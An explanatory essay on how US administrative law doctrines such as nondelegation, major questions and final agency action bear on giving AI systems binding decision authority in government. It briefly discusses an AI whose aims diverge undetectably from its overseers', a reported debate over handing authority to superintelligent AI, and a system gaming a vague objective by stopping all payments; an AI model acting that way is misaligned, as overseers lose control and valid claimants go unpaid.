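# What administrative law teaches about handing binding decision authority to AI

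## Agencies, delegated power and the comparison with AI

Administrative law governs where government agencies get their powers, what procedures they must follow, and what a court can do when they go wrong. It exists because legislatures leave much of the detail of governing to specialists. A legislature can decide that the air should be safe to breathe, but it is poorly equipped to work out how much fine soot a cubic metre of air may hold, so it sets up an agency of experts with the authority to decide. Those experts then know more about the subject than either the legislature or the judges who hear complaints about the agency. Much of administrative law is meant to keep agencies under control without losing the expertise they were created to provide.

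AI systems raise a version of the same difficulty because they can produce risk estimates or eligibility findings that the responsible official has neither the time nor the knowledge to check, and somebody's licence or pension may depend on the result. Administrative law has dealt with this kind of dependence on experts for more than a century. United States federal law is the main example here.

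### What an agency is and where its power comes from

The main US statute on administrative agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed in June 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) explains that the Act defines an agency broadly, as "each authority of the Government of the United States", but excludes Congress, the courts, the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia, and, for most purposes, certain military authorities. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency either. In borderline cases, courts ask whether a body has "substantial independent authority". One court held that the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums, was not an agency because it did not regulate anyone or control how federal money was allocated. Another court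 looked for the power to investigate and the "authority to make final and binding decisions". A committee that only advises the President is not an agency.

Congress creates an agency, which has only the powers that a statute delegates to it, such as writing rules, deciding who gets a benefit or a licence, and taking violators to court. The statute must also give the agency some guidance, which lawyers call an intelligible principle.

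The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts the modern history of administrative law in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to deal with the railroads. He finds in it a recurring dilemma that he calls the "capability-accountability trap". To govern a new technology, a government has to become more expert, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to tell whether it is acting in their interest. Justice John Paul Stevens described the difficulty for judges when he said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during the deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case full of technical argument about emissions.

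### Rules, adjudications and the courts

The APA sorts most of what agencies do into rules and adjudications, and prescribes different procedures for each. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes rulemaking as essentially legislative, with the agency stating a policy that will apply in future, usually to a whole class of people. Adjudication settles the past or present rights of particular parties and ends in an order. For example, a national limit on soot is a rule, while finding that a veteran qualifies for a disability pension is an adjudication, as is granting or refusing a licence. The distinction is not always clear, since the statutory definition of a rule includes the setting of rates, for instance, even where only one company will charge them.

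A rule with the force of law, or legislative rule, normally has to go through notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and then publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, in most cases at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This process was light in 1946 but has grown much heavier. Caputo gives the recent example of the revised federal standard for fine particles in the air, where changing a single number took three years, some 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court held that judges may not demand more procedure for such rules than the statute does, though Congress may, and often has. The Act also exempts some subjects, among them military and foreign affairs,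 grants, benefits and contracts.

The APA's requirements for adjudication are more uneven. Where another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", the APA requires something close to a trial, usually before an administrative law judge, an agency official whose tenure and pay the law protects. The federal government has over 1,900 of these judges, most of them at the Social Security Administration. Where no statute calls for such a hearing, the APA prescribes almost no procedures. ACUS describes this informal adjudication as by far the most common form of government action. Other statutes and the constitutional right to due process fill part of the gap, but the APA requires least for high-volume individual decisions, which are an obvious thing to automate with AI.

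A person harmed by a federal agency can sue in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that the person must have suffered a concrete injury that a court can trace to the agency, that the agency must have finished deciding, and that no statute may rule out review. The court checks whether the agency had statutory authority for the decision, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether the decision was reasonable and adequately explained (arbitrary-and-capricious review). The court can set the decision aside or order the agency to do something it has unlawfully withheld or delayed, but under the Administrative Procedure Act it cannot award money.

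Much of this law has changed in the past two years or so. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Jarkesy* (2024), it moved certain civil penalties from agencies' in-house tribunals to ordinary courts. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Caputo reads these cases as a single effort that sacrifices expertise to move authority towards institutions that outsiders can understand and blame.

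### Binding decisions, advice and five roles for AI

A binding determination is a finding or decision that, unlike advice, changes someone's legal rights or duties without their consent. The closest American equivalent is "final agency action", which courts use to decide what a person may challenge. The test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), and the Congressional Research Service treats it as the dominant approach. The action must mark the end of the agency's decision-making, so a draft or proposal does not count. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

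A document's title does not determine whether courts treat it as a final agency action. One appeals court refused to review a document titled "Final Guidance" because companies could ignore it without legal penalty. The same court later treated an agency's findings as final because it was clear how the agency would act on them. In several other decisions, courts have considered an action's "practical effect".

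Expert advice can count as a final action even when another body has the formal authority to decide. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), the Fisheries Service had written a scientific opinion for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was considering whether to reregister certain insecticides. The manufacturers sued over the opinion before the EPA had acted on it. The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that the manufacturers could challenge the EPA's eventual order. The appeals court disagreed and held that the opinion was itself a final action. An AI system could easily end up in the position of the Service's scientists, supplying a technical finding that the body with formal authority will in practice follow. One such finding is an AI-derived technical determination, which is an estimate, classification or threshold that comes mainly from an AI system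 and that an agency presents as a matter of expertise.

How close such a finding comes to binding anyone depends on the job the system has. There are roughly five possibilities:

1. It calculates. The system supplies a number or a category, such as the expected deaths at a given level of pollution, and an official works it into a decision.
2. It advises. The system recommends an outcome. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the head of the government's personnel office, discusses systems that propose which job applicants fail the minimum qualifications.
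3. It drafts. The system writes the decision or the rule, perhaps with the reasons as well. According to Dooling and Ascher, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, the Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to have Google's Gemini draft rules.
4. It decides unless a human objects. The output takes effect by itself if nobody steps in. Agencies already run on this pattern with human judges: an administrative law judge's initial decision automatically becomes the agency's decision unless a party appeals or the agency takes the case up.
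5. It decides finally. No official stands between the output and its effect. The White House budget office gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm, where waiting for a person's approval would be impracticable.

Only the fourth and fifth arrangements make the output binding by design. In the other three a person decides, at least on paper, but a calculation can still settle a case. If a statute grants a benefit to everyone above a certain score, whatever calculates the score has more or less decided who gets the benefit. Kupor's memo addresses this problem with a "functional, not formal" test based on what in fact supplied the justification for the decision. Under the memo, if officials ratify a system's outputs without looking at the underlying record, the output counts as a principal basis of the decision, whatever the workflow chart shows.

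### What agencies do with AI now

The phrase "principal basis" comes from the budget office's government-wide instructions, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They define a use of AI as high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these duties in writing.

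Federal agencies list their AI uses every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most uses, 447, but the Department of Veterans Affairs had nearly half of the high-impact ones, 215. Government Executive reports that the total more than doubled from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise from a larger 2024 figure. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth. Among uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet in service.

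These figures roughly indicate how much AI agencies use, but they are a poor measure of how many binding determinations depend on it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, and other agencies leave out national security uses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial software without listing them individually, though never high-impact uses. The high-impact category also covers more than binding decisions. Its Veterans Affairs entries include a voice bot for call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data, neither of which changes anyone's legal rights by itself.

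Agencies also classify their own systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged as sensitive, including nine Justice Department law enforcement tools. The stated reason in more than half of these cases was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be right in each case, but it is hard for an outsider to check. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in service also lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

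Agencies have begun to use AI in rulemaking as well as in individual cases. Dooling and Ascher report that the EPA has said it will use AI to help review public comments. They also describe a recent final rule in which the Department of Veterans Affairs implied that it had used AI but declined to say how.

None of these agencies proposes to let AI govern. Whether people should ever hand over authority on that scale became a public argument in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited public remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of life-critical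 decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The argument for a handover is by analogy with self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths once the machine is demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke publicly against a handover. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

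Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". His main complaint was that the Axios report had conflated AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

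The distinction is sensible, but much of what agencies do falls on both sides of it. Ruling on a disability claim is a task with a beginning and an end, which an AI system might do quickly and well, but it is also an exercise of government power over a citizen who did not agree to the result.

### Caputo's comparison

Administrative law deals with that overlap every day, so it may have something to teach. Caputo (2025) states the idea most fully in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, an earlier paper written for a workshop at a machine learning conference. He asks only when people should let AI systems make decisions about how to govern AI, and he tests his answers on three choices that AI companies face, including where to set the threshold for a full safety evaluation. Most earlier scholarship had asked how AI might change administrative law, while Caputo asks how administrative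 law might inform the use of AI.

The argument rests on two problems that political scientists have long studied in agencies. One is "information asymmetry": the agency knows more about its subject than the legislature that gave it power or the court that reviews it. The other is "preference divergence": the agency may come to want something different from what its creators wanted, because the industry it regulates has captured it or because of pressures inside the organisation. Each makes the other worse. An ignorant overseer could safely trust an expert who shared its aims, and a knowledgeable one could catch an expert who didn't. People who delegate to an advanced AI system are in much the same position, since they may be unable to follow its decisions and unable to tell whether its aims match theirs. If the two situations really are alike, then tools that work on agencies may be worth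 trying on AI. Caputo draws five lessons:

- It is possible to give an expert body real power and still keep it tied to its purpose, though the balance between the two needs constant adjustment.
- Delegation should be for specific and limited purposes, and some decisions may be best left out of it altogether.
- Procedural duties, such as giving the true reasons for a decision and considering all the evidence, can partly make up for an overseer's inability to judge whether the decision is correct.
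- Public participation makes decisions better, because affected people know things the experts don't, and it makes them more legitimate.
- Relying on someone else's greater competence is not always a bad idea.

Caputo presents this as preliminary and grants that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance. The paper reports no experiment and no case of anyone governing an AI system this way. It relies on the similarity between the two situations and on the long but mixed record of agencies.

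Caputo asks what experience with administrative law suggests to anyone designing a grant of authority to an AI system, whether that is Congress, a company or an international body. Most lawyers in this area are instead working out what the law now allows agencies to do with AI. That answer has to come from statutes, court decisions and executive instructions, and it binds agencies whether or not it is wise.

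What administrative law requires often differs from what would be good design for an AI decision system. The APA lets agencies settle most individual cases with almost no prescribed procedure, but that is little reason to think so little procedure would suit a system that decides a million claims a year. Under *Vermont Yankee*, a judge generally could not require an extra round of expert testing for every AI-assisted rule, even if convinced it was needed, though Congress could require it by statute. The APA also does not require an AI company that sets a danger threshold for its own models to publish its reasons or answer comments, because the company is not an agency, though the case for doing both may be just as strong.

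## How specific the instructions to a delegate must be

Anyone who delegates a decision has to give some instruction about how to make it. For Congress, the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its power to make law, sets the minimum. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers". Read strictly, those words would leave agencies with almost nothing to do, since even filling in the details of a law involves choices. The Supreme Court therefore lets Congress leave choices to agencies as long as it also guides them. Since then, the argument has mostly been about how much guidance is enough, and anyone writing instructions for an AI system faces the same practical problem.

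### The test from 1928 to 2025

The usual starting point is *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust customs duties to offset differences between American and foreign production costs, and an importer objected that Congress could not delegate its taxing power so loosely. The Court upheld the arrangement and laid down the rule, quoted by Milner in *Into the Multiverse*, that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to which the person fixing the rates "is directed to conform".

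Congress has failed this test only twice, both times in 1935 and over the New Deal's National Industrial Recovery Act. The provision in *Panama Refining* let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but gave him no policy or criterion for deciding whether or when to do so. *Schechter Poultry* involved a code governing the sale and slaughter of live chickens. The President could approve such "codes of fair competition" for any trade in the country, with little to guide him except the general aims of rehabilitating, correcting and expanding the economy. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called this "delegation running riot", as Whittington and Iuliano recount in *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*.

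Since then the Court has accepted some very loose instructions. Agencies may set "just and reasonable" rates and regulate in the "public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) also lists a power to set "fair and equitable" prices. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court upheld the part of the Clean Air Act that tells the EPA to limit soot and other pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary. It added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. Congress need say very little when an agency is only defining which grain stores count as "country elevators", but much more when the agency's decision will affect the whole economy.

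*Gundy v. United States* (2019) came closer to breaking the pattern. Congress had created a register of sex offenders and let the Attorney General specify how it applied to people convicted before the law passed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring all earlier offenders to register as soon as feasible. This left the Attorney General to deal only with feasibility, although the provision seems to set no limits when read alone. The National Association for Public Defense's *Gundy v. United States* quotes her as saying that the inquiry "always begins (and often almost ends) with statutory interpretation". Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the whole approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others dissented and proposed a stricter test that would separate policy from detail.

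In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices kept the old test, despite expectations of a major change. Kagan, now writing for a majority, said the test requires Congress to make clear both "the general policy" that the agency is to pursue and "the boundaries" of its authority. She also asked whether the standards let courts and the public tell whether the agency had followed the law.

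The case shows how the two parts work. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The challengers called this a tax and argued that Congress had to set a number, such as a rate or a cap. Kagan replied, using an example from the oral argument, that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but barely constrain the agency, because the programme could never cost nearly that much. "Sufficient" rules out collecting too much as well as too little.

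A requirement that the money be sufficient would do little to limit the FCC if it could define the subsidised services however it wished. The majority read other parts of the statute to require that a service be essential to education, health or safety, already used by a substantial majority of residential customers, and available at affordable rates. The limits therefore came from several provisions read together, none of which contained a dollar figure.

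### Limits the delegate chooses for itself

*Whitman* also held that an agency cannot fix an unlawfully vague grant of power by setting its own limits, or "adopting in its discretion a limiting construction", as the official summary in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases* puts it. The appeals court had thought that the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act gave the agency no intelligible principle to follow, and had left it a chance to find a narrower reading. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because deciding how much of an unlimited power to use is itself the kind of choice that Congress is supposed to make.

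Suppose Congress told an agency to let an AI system "improve" a benefits programme, and the system settled on shortening the average wait for a decision. Even if it pursued that aim with perfect consistency, a sufficiently specific instruction would still be missing, because nobody with the authority to weigh speed against accuracy would have done so. The same would be true if the company that sold the system had chosen the aim.

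A delegate can still add limits to an adequate instruction. The communications statute let the FCC adopt further principles consistent with the ones Congress had listed, and Kagan saw nothing improper in an agency restraining itself further. By the same reasoning, an AI system could apply a stricter standard of accuracy than its instructions require. But the people granting the authority shouldn't count a standard the system adopts itself as part of the guidance they gave it.

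### Decisions too important for vague words

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a court asks whether Congress gave enough guidance along with a power. The major questions doctrine concerns whether Congress granted the power at all. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, it must point to clear authorisation, and an ambiguous phrase in an old statute is not enough. On this basis the Court held that the words "waive or modify" did not authorise cancelling $430 billion of student debt, and that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not authorise pushing the country away from coal.

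The largest such dispute so far ended on February 20, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 emergency statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump relied on those two words to put tariffs on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Six justices held that the statute does not authorise any tariffs.

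Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways, so its exact form is still in dispute even though the result is clear.

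Roberts also said that when Congress means to hand over tariff power, it uses a word like "duty", caps the rate and often limits the time. One statute allows a surcharge of at most 15% for at most 150 days, and others require an investigation and published findings first. These statutes are good models for granting authority to an AI system because they show that Congress can set precise limits when it wants to.

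None of the Court's major questions cases mentioned here involved AI. Whether the doctrine applies depends on how much power an agency claims, so an agency that uses a model to do work it already does probably raises no major question. Its legal case would be weaker if it read a general duty to "administer" a programme as permission for a model to rewrite the eligibility rules for the whole country.

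Caputo applies the idea to AI governance. He suggests that some choices, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, may be important enough that humans should make them, or at least instruct and oversee the AI closely. By contrast, he thinks an AI could research and propose the threshold at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, if it had clear guidance and followed a set process, though an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. That division seems sensible, but the court cases don't clearly define what counts as major. The justices looked at the money involved, the number of people affected and whether anyone had claimed such a power before. An AI company would have little precedent of this kind to consult.

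### Does a mathematical objective meet the test?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that machine learning should pass the intelligible-principle test easily. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle, and courts have accepted goals as loose as "the public interest".
2. To say that an intelligible principle must guide an agency is to say that its actions must serve some goal.
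3. A machine-learning system cannot work without a goal. Humans have to give it an objective function, which is a formula that scores its possible outputs, and training adjusts the system to raise the score.
4. If a broad, qualitative goal is good enough, then a precise and measurable one must be too.
5. A Congress that knowingly authorised machine learning would understand that the system needed a goal, and would probably state one more clearly than usual.

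They concluded that such a law would be unlikely to violate the doctrine. *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a shorter version in The Regulatory Review, goes further and states that objective functions "certainly" satisfy the test.

They are probably right about the outcome, if only because the test is so easy to pass. The fourth step is the weak one, because it equates exactness with guidance. The $5 trillion figure, for example, is exact but gives the agency almost no direction. An objective function also covers only half of the current test. It supplies something like a policy, because it gives the system a quantity to increase or reduce, but it sets no boundaries unless somebody adds constraints on what the system may do to improve its score.

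It also matters who wrote the formula. Coglianese and Lehr first imagine that Congress itself authorises machine learning, but they think it more likely that an agency head will adopt a system under an ordinary statute that never mentions it. The formula is then the agency's own choice, and under *Whitman*, an agency can't cure an unconstitutional delegation by adopting its own limits. Whether the delegation is constitutional therefore depends on whether the statute contains a principle, not on the formula. Coglianese and Lehr partly recognise this difficulty in a footnote, where they suggest that a system might deserve extra scrutiny from judges when only low-level staff chose its objectives.

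Those staff make more choices than it may seem. Suppose an agency wants to catch improper payments. No database reliably marks which past payments were improper, so an engineer might use the payments that auditors later reversed. Those reversals are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the agency cares about. A system trained on them will learn to find the errors that auditors looked for. It will treat errors they never looked for as proper payments, and will count a valid payment as improper if the recipient was wrongly accused and did not appeal. The objective is still mathematically exact, but it measures how well the system matches auditors' past decisions, not how well it finds improper payments.

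The engineer must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the system's estimate of the probability that a payment is improper, *a* the harm of stopping a valid payment and *b* the harm of letting an improper one through. Stopping the payment has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and paying it has an expected harm of *pb*, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should stop any payment that is more likely than not to be improper. If stopping a valid payment is nine times as bad, it should stop only those with a probability above 90%. The formula doesn't determine the ratio of *a* to *b*. Choosing that ratio is a value choice, and the statute may contain nothing about it.

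Language models fit the argument even less well. They have objective functions too, but the company that built the model chose them, typically to make it predict text and then to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. The agency then steers the finished model with written instructions. The third premise is still true, but it no longer supports the argument, because the exact formula does not express the agency's goal, which appears only in those instructions. Language models can also draft rules themselves, whereas Coglianese and Lehr assumed that algorithms could not write regulatory content from scratch and that humans would have to supply the possible rules.

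In one respect this makes the old test more relevant, because written instructions to a model look a lot like a statute. A good model would very likely understand the request for sufficient pizza. But when a statute is unclear, a court can decide what it means and hold the agency to that reading, as the justices did in *Gundy*. A model has to interpret its instructions as it goes, perhaps differently from one case to the next, and its reading takes effect unless somebody checks. The FCC requires the private company that manages its subsidy fund to ask the Commission when the rules are unclear or do not cover a situation. An AI system could work under the same rule, provided it can recognise those situations.

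### An example: improper payments

It helps to compare two hypothetical instructions that Congress might give to an agency that wants an AI system to stop bad payments before they go out.

| | The vague instruction | The specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Reduce improper payments" | Find overpayments and payments to people who do not qualify, but leave underpayments to staff |
| Data | Anything the agency can get | Payment, wage and death records only |
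| Errors | No stated limit | At most 2% of the payments the system stops may be valid, as measured by a random audit every quarter |
| Duration | Indefinite | Three years, unless Congress renews it |

A court would probably uphold the vague instruction to "reduce improper payments." Judges would interpret "improper" using other parts of the law that define who is entitled to what, and they would assume that the agency must keep paying valid claims. A system given only those three words would lack this context. The instruction sets no minimum on what the agency pays out, so the system could satisfy it by stopping all payments, including valid ones.

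The specific version deals with this mainly through its error ceiling, whose effect depends heavily on its wording. Suppose that 50,000 of a million payments are improper and the system stops 40,000 payments. If no more than 2% of the stopped payments may be valid, the system can wrongly stop at most 800. If the system may instead stop no more than 2% of all valid payments, the limit is 2% of 950,000, or 19,000, and nearly half of the payments it stopped could be valid. Congress would have to know which limit it was choosing, and it would need the random audit to find out whether the system was staying within it.

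The list of permitted data sets a boundary that an objective function does not. Without it, the system could use a person's neighbourhood or their relatives' records whenever these improved its score. The expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the grant in light of evidence it did not have when it wrote the law, since both the models and the pattern of errors in a benefits programme will change. The 150-day limit on the tariff surcharge does something similar over a much shorter period.

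Instructions this specific can become outdated. In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers complained that Congress had let the FCC update its definition of universal service over time. Kagan replied that if Congress had defined it as a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. In the invented instruction, the list of data sources is the part most likely to become outdated. Congress could reasonably let the agency add to the list but set the error ceiling itself, since the ceiling determines how many people with valid claims will go without their money.

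### A test that statutes almost never fail

The Supreme Court has struck down only two provisions under the nondelegation doctrine, both in the same statute, so the doctrine may seem an odd source of lessons. The Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls it "remarkably lax", and *Nondelegation as Constitutional Symbolism* (Hickman, 2021) describes it as "largely moribund for decades". Hickman expected that even replacing the current test with a stricter one would change little in practice.

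Whittington and Iuliano make the most damaging case, using a dataset they compiled of more than 2,000 state and federal nondelegation challenges from 1789 to 1940. They found that judges often spoke sternly about the nondelegation doctrine but rarely enforced it, and that it did not really hold back broad delegations in any period. This contradicts the common belief among lawyers that courts enforced the doctrine vigorously until the New Deal and then gave up. If the finding is right, nobody can point to a time when a demanding version of the rule made legislatures write better instructions. The data cannot rule out that some legislators drafted more carefully because the doctrine existed, but that is speculation.

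Gray (2023) answers that reports of the nondelegation doctrine's impotence are "greatly exaggerated". Gray has a point, because counting invalidated statutes misses the cases in which judges uphold a statute but interpret it in a way that limits the delegated power. In *Gundy*, the statute seemed to give the Attorney General broad discretion, but the plurality read it as granting only a narrow power over feasibility. After *Consumers' Research*, the FCC would break the law if it raised far more than its programmes needed. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by interpreting the emergency statute, which remained in force.

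The objection is still right that an instruction can pass the constitutional test and be a poor one, so someone designing a grant of authority to an AI system should aim well above that test. Congress can be vague partly because the rest of the statute and the courts help limit what its words mean. In a 1943 broadcasting case, the Court approved regulation in the "public interest" and said that the phrase took its meaning from the statute's purpose and other requirements, and was not a mere reference to the general welfare. A company that tells a model to act in the public interest has no such statute to give the phrase meaning, and no court to read limits into it.

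## Which questions count as technical

However carefully Congress writes an instruction, whoever carries it out still has questions to answer. A common proposal is to give the technical questions to AI and keep the value choices for people. That only works if people can tell which is which, and "technical" can describe at least four different jobs. Take soot in the air as an example:

- Finding a fact: how much soot was in a city's air last year, on average.
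- Applying a fixed standard: if the legal limit is 9 micrograms per cubic metre and the average was 10, the city has failed.
- Exercising discretion: the law lets an official pick among several permitted outcomes, such as which of two factories to inspect first.
- Making a value choice: someone decides how much illness from soot is acceptable, and who should bear it.

Discretion is the room the law leaves a decision-maker, and the amount of it doesn't determine whether a decision involves a value choice. An official with complete discretion over the date of a hearing makes hardly any value choice, while a scientist with no formal discretion may make a large one by deciding that a doubtful study is good enough to count.

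### Laws that wait for a fact

American courts dealt with fact-finding early, in disputes over foreign trade. The Tariff Act of 1890 exempted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides from import duties. Congress wanted reciprocal treatment from the countries that sold them, so it told the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress itself set the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten on tea. Importers objected that the act let the President make law.

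In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection. The majority reasoned that Congress had written the whole law in advance and made part of it depend on an event, and that the President was a "mere agent" who found out whether the event had happened. The justices relied on a case from the Napoleonic Wars, when Congress had made the return of a trade ban depend on whether Britain or France stopped interfering with neutral American shipping. They also listed about a century of similar statutes, including an 1866 ban on imported cattle that the Treasury could lift for any country whose cattle would not spread disease.

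Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller agreed with the outcome of the case but thought this part of the Act unconstitutional. They said that in the wartime statutes Congress had defined the event and the President only had to confirm it, but "unequal and unreasonable" was not a defined event. The President also had discretion over how long a suspension lasted, which the majority admitted but treated as a detail of enforcement.

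Lamar and Fuller seem to have had the stronger argument. Whether a country's cattle carry disease does not depend on what the Treasury wants, and two competent vets with the same evidence should eventually agree on it. Two trade experts could study every tariff schedule and still disagree about whether a duty on American flour was unreasonable. An AI system could now compile those schedules in minutes and work out which duties were unequal, but it could not determine from the schedules alone which were unreasonable.

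The distinction came back in the stricter test that Justice Gorsuch proposed in *Gundy* (2019). According to his dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, Congress may hand over three kinds of work:

1. It may let others "fill up the details" once it has made the policy decisions about private conduct.
2. It may write a rule and make its application depend on facts that the executive finds. Gorsuch's example is the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress declared lawful on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct ships on the East River.
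3. It may give the other branches responsibilities that are not legislative, for instance where a statute overlaps with the President's own powers over foreign affairs.

Justice Gorsuch would apply this test by asking whether a statute assigns only fact-finding, whether it lists the facts and the criteria for judging them, and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments. His test is not the law. Legal Planet's *Justice Gorsuch v. the Administrative State* (2019) raised the question of how much modern regulation would survive it, especially at agencies such as the EPA. Later that year, Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration", but in 2025 he joined the majority that kept the old test.

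Still, a grant of authority that confined an AI system to finding facts would have a good chance of being upheld even under Gorsuch's approach, so drafters have a reason to describe as much of the system's task as possible as fact-finding. His own example shows how easily a policy choice can be described that way. He suggested that Congress could have required every past offender to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no "imminent hazard to the public safety". Congress could also have told the Attorney General to study whether the risk of reoffending falls with time. A model trained on criminal records could estimate each person's risk, perhaps very well, but it could not learn from the records whether a 4% chance of reoffending within five years is an imminent hazard. If Congress does not name the percentage, whoever sets the cut-off decides what counts as an imminent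 hazard, even though the statute presents the whole task as fact-finding.

### The forecast that cut the budget

The hardest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because there the delegated task really did look like arithmetic. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling ceiling on the federal deficit for each year up to 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the ceiling, spending cuts followed automatically:

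1. The directors of the White House and congressional budget offices jointly estimated revenue, spending and economic growth, and worked out any cuts programme by programme.
2. The Comptroller General, who heads the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed their report and issued his own, explaining any differences.
3. The President had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report. The Act forbade him to "modify or recalculate" any of the figures.

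The statute also told the forecasters what to assume, for example that existing tax and spending laws would mostly continue. Defenders of the Act therefore called the Comptroller General's duties "ministerial and mechanical", but the Court disagreed because he had to judge facts that affected how the Act applied and interpret the Act to know which calculations it required. The majority held that this was executing the law. An officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, and Congress had kept the power to remove the Comptroller General, so the Court struck down the automatic cuts.

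The justices did not hold that a deficit forecast is too political to delegate, and an officer answerable to the President could presumably have made the same forecast. The lower court did address delegation. In *Synar v. United States* (1986), three judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that the Act gave away no lawmaking power, because the only discretion it conferred was in finding and predicting facts. The Comptroller General did not have to decide what a "fair price" was or what served the public interest. The judges admitted that the forecast took a good deal of judgment and that people faithfully following the same instructions could reach different results. They did not need to decide the delegation question, since they struck down the cuts on the same ground that the Supreme Court later used, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

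So the District Court called the task factual when it considered delegation, and then executive when it considered who could perform it. These descriptions are consistent, because finding facts is a large part of what executive officials do, and a task can be factual without being clerical. Someone who defends an AI system's role by saying that it "only" forecasts has shown, at most, that the system is not making law.

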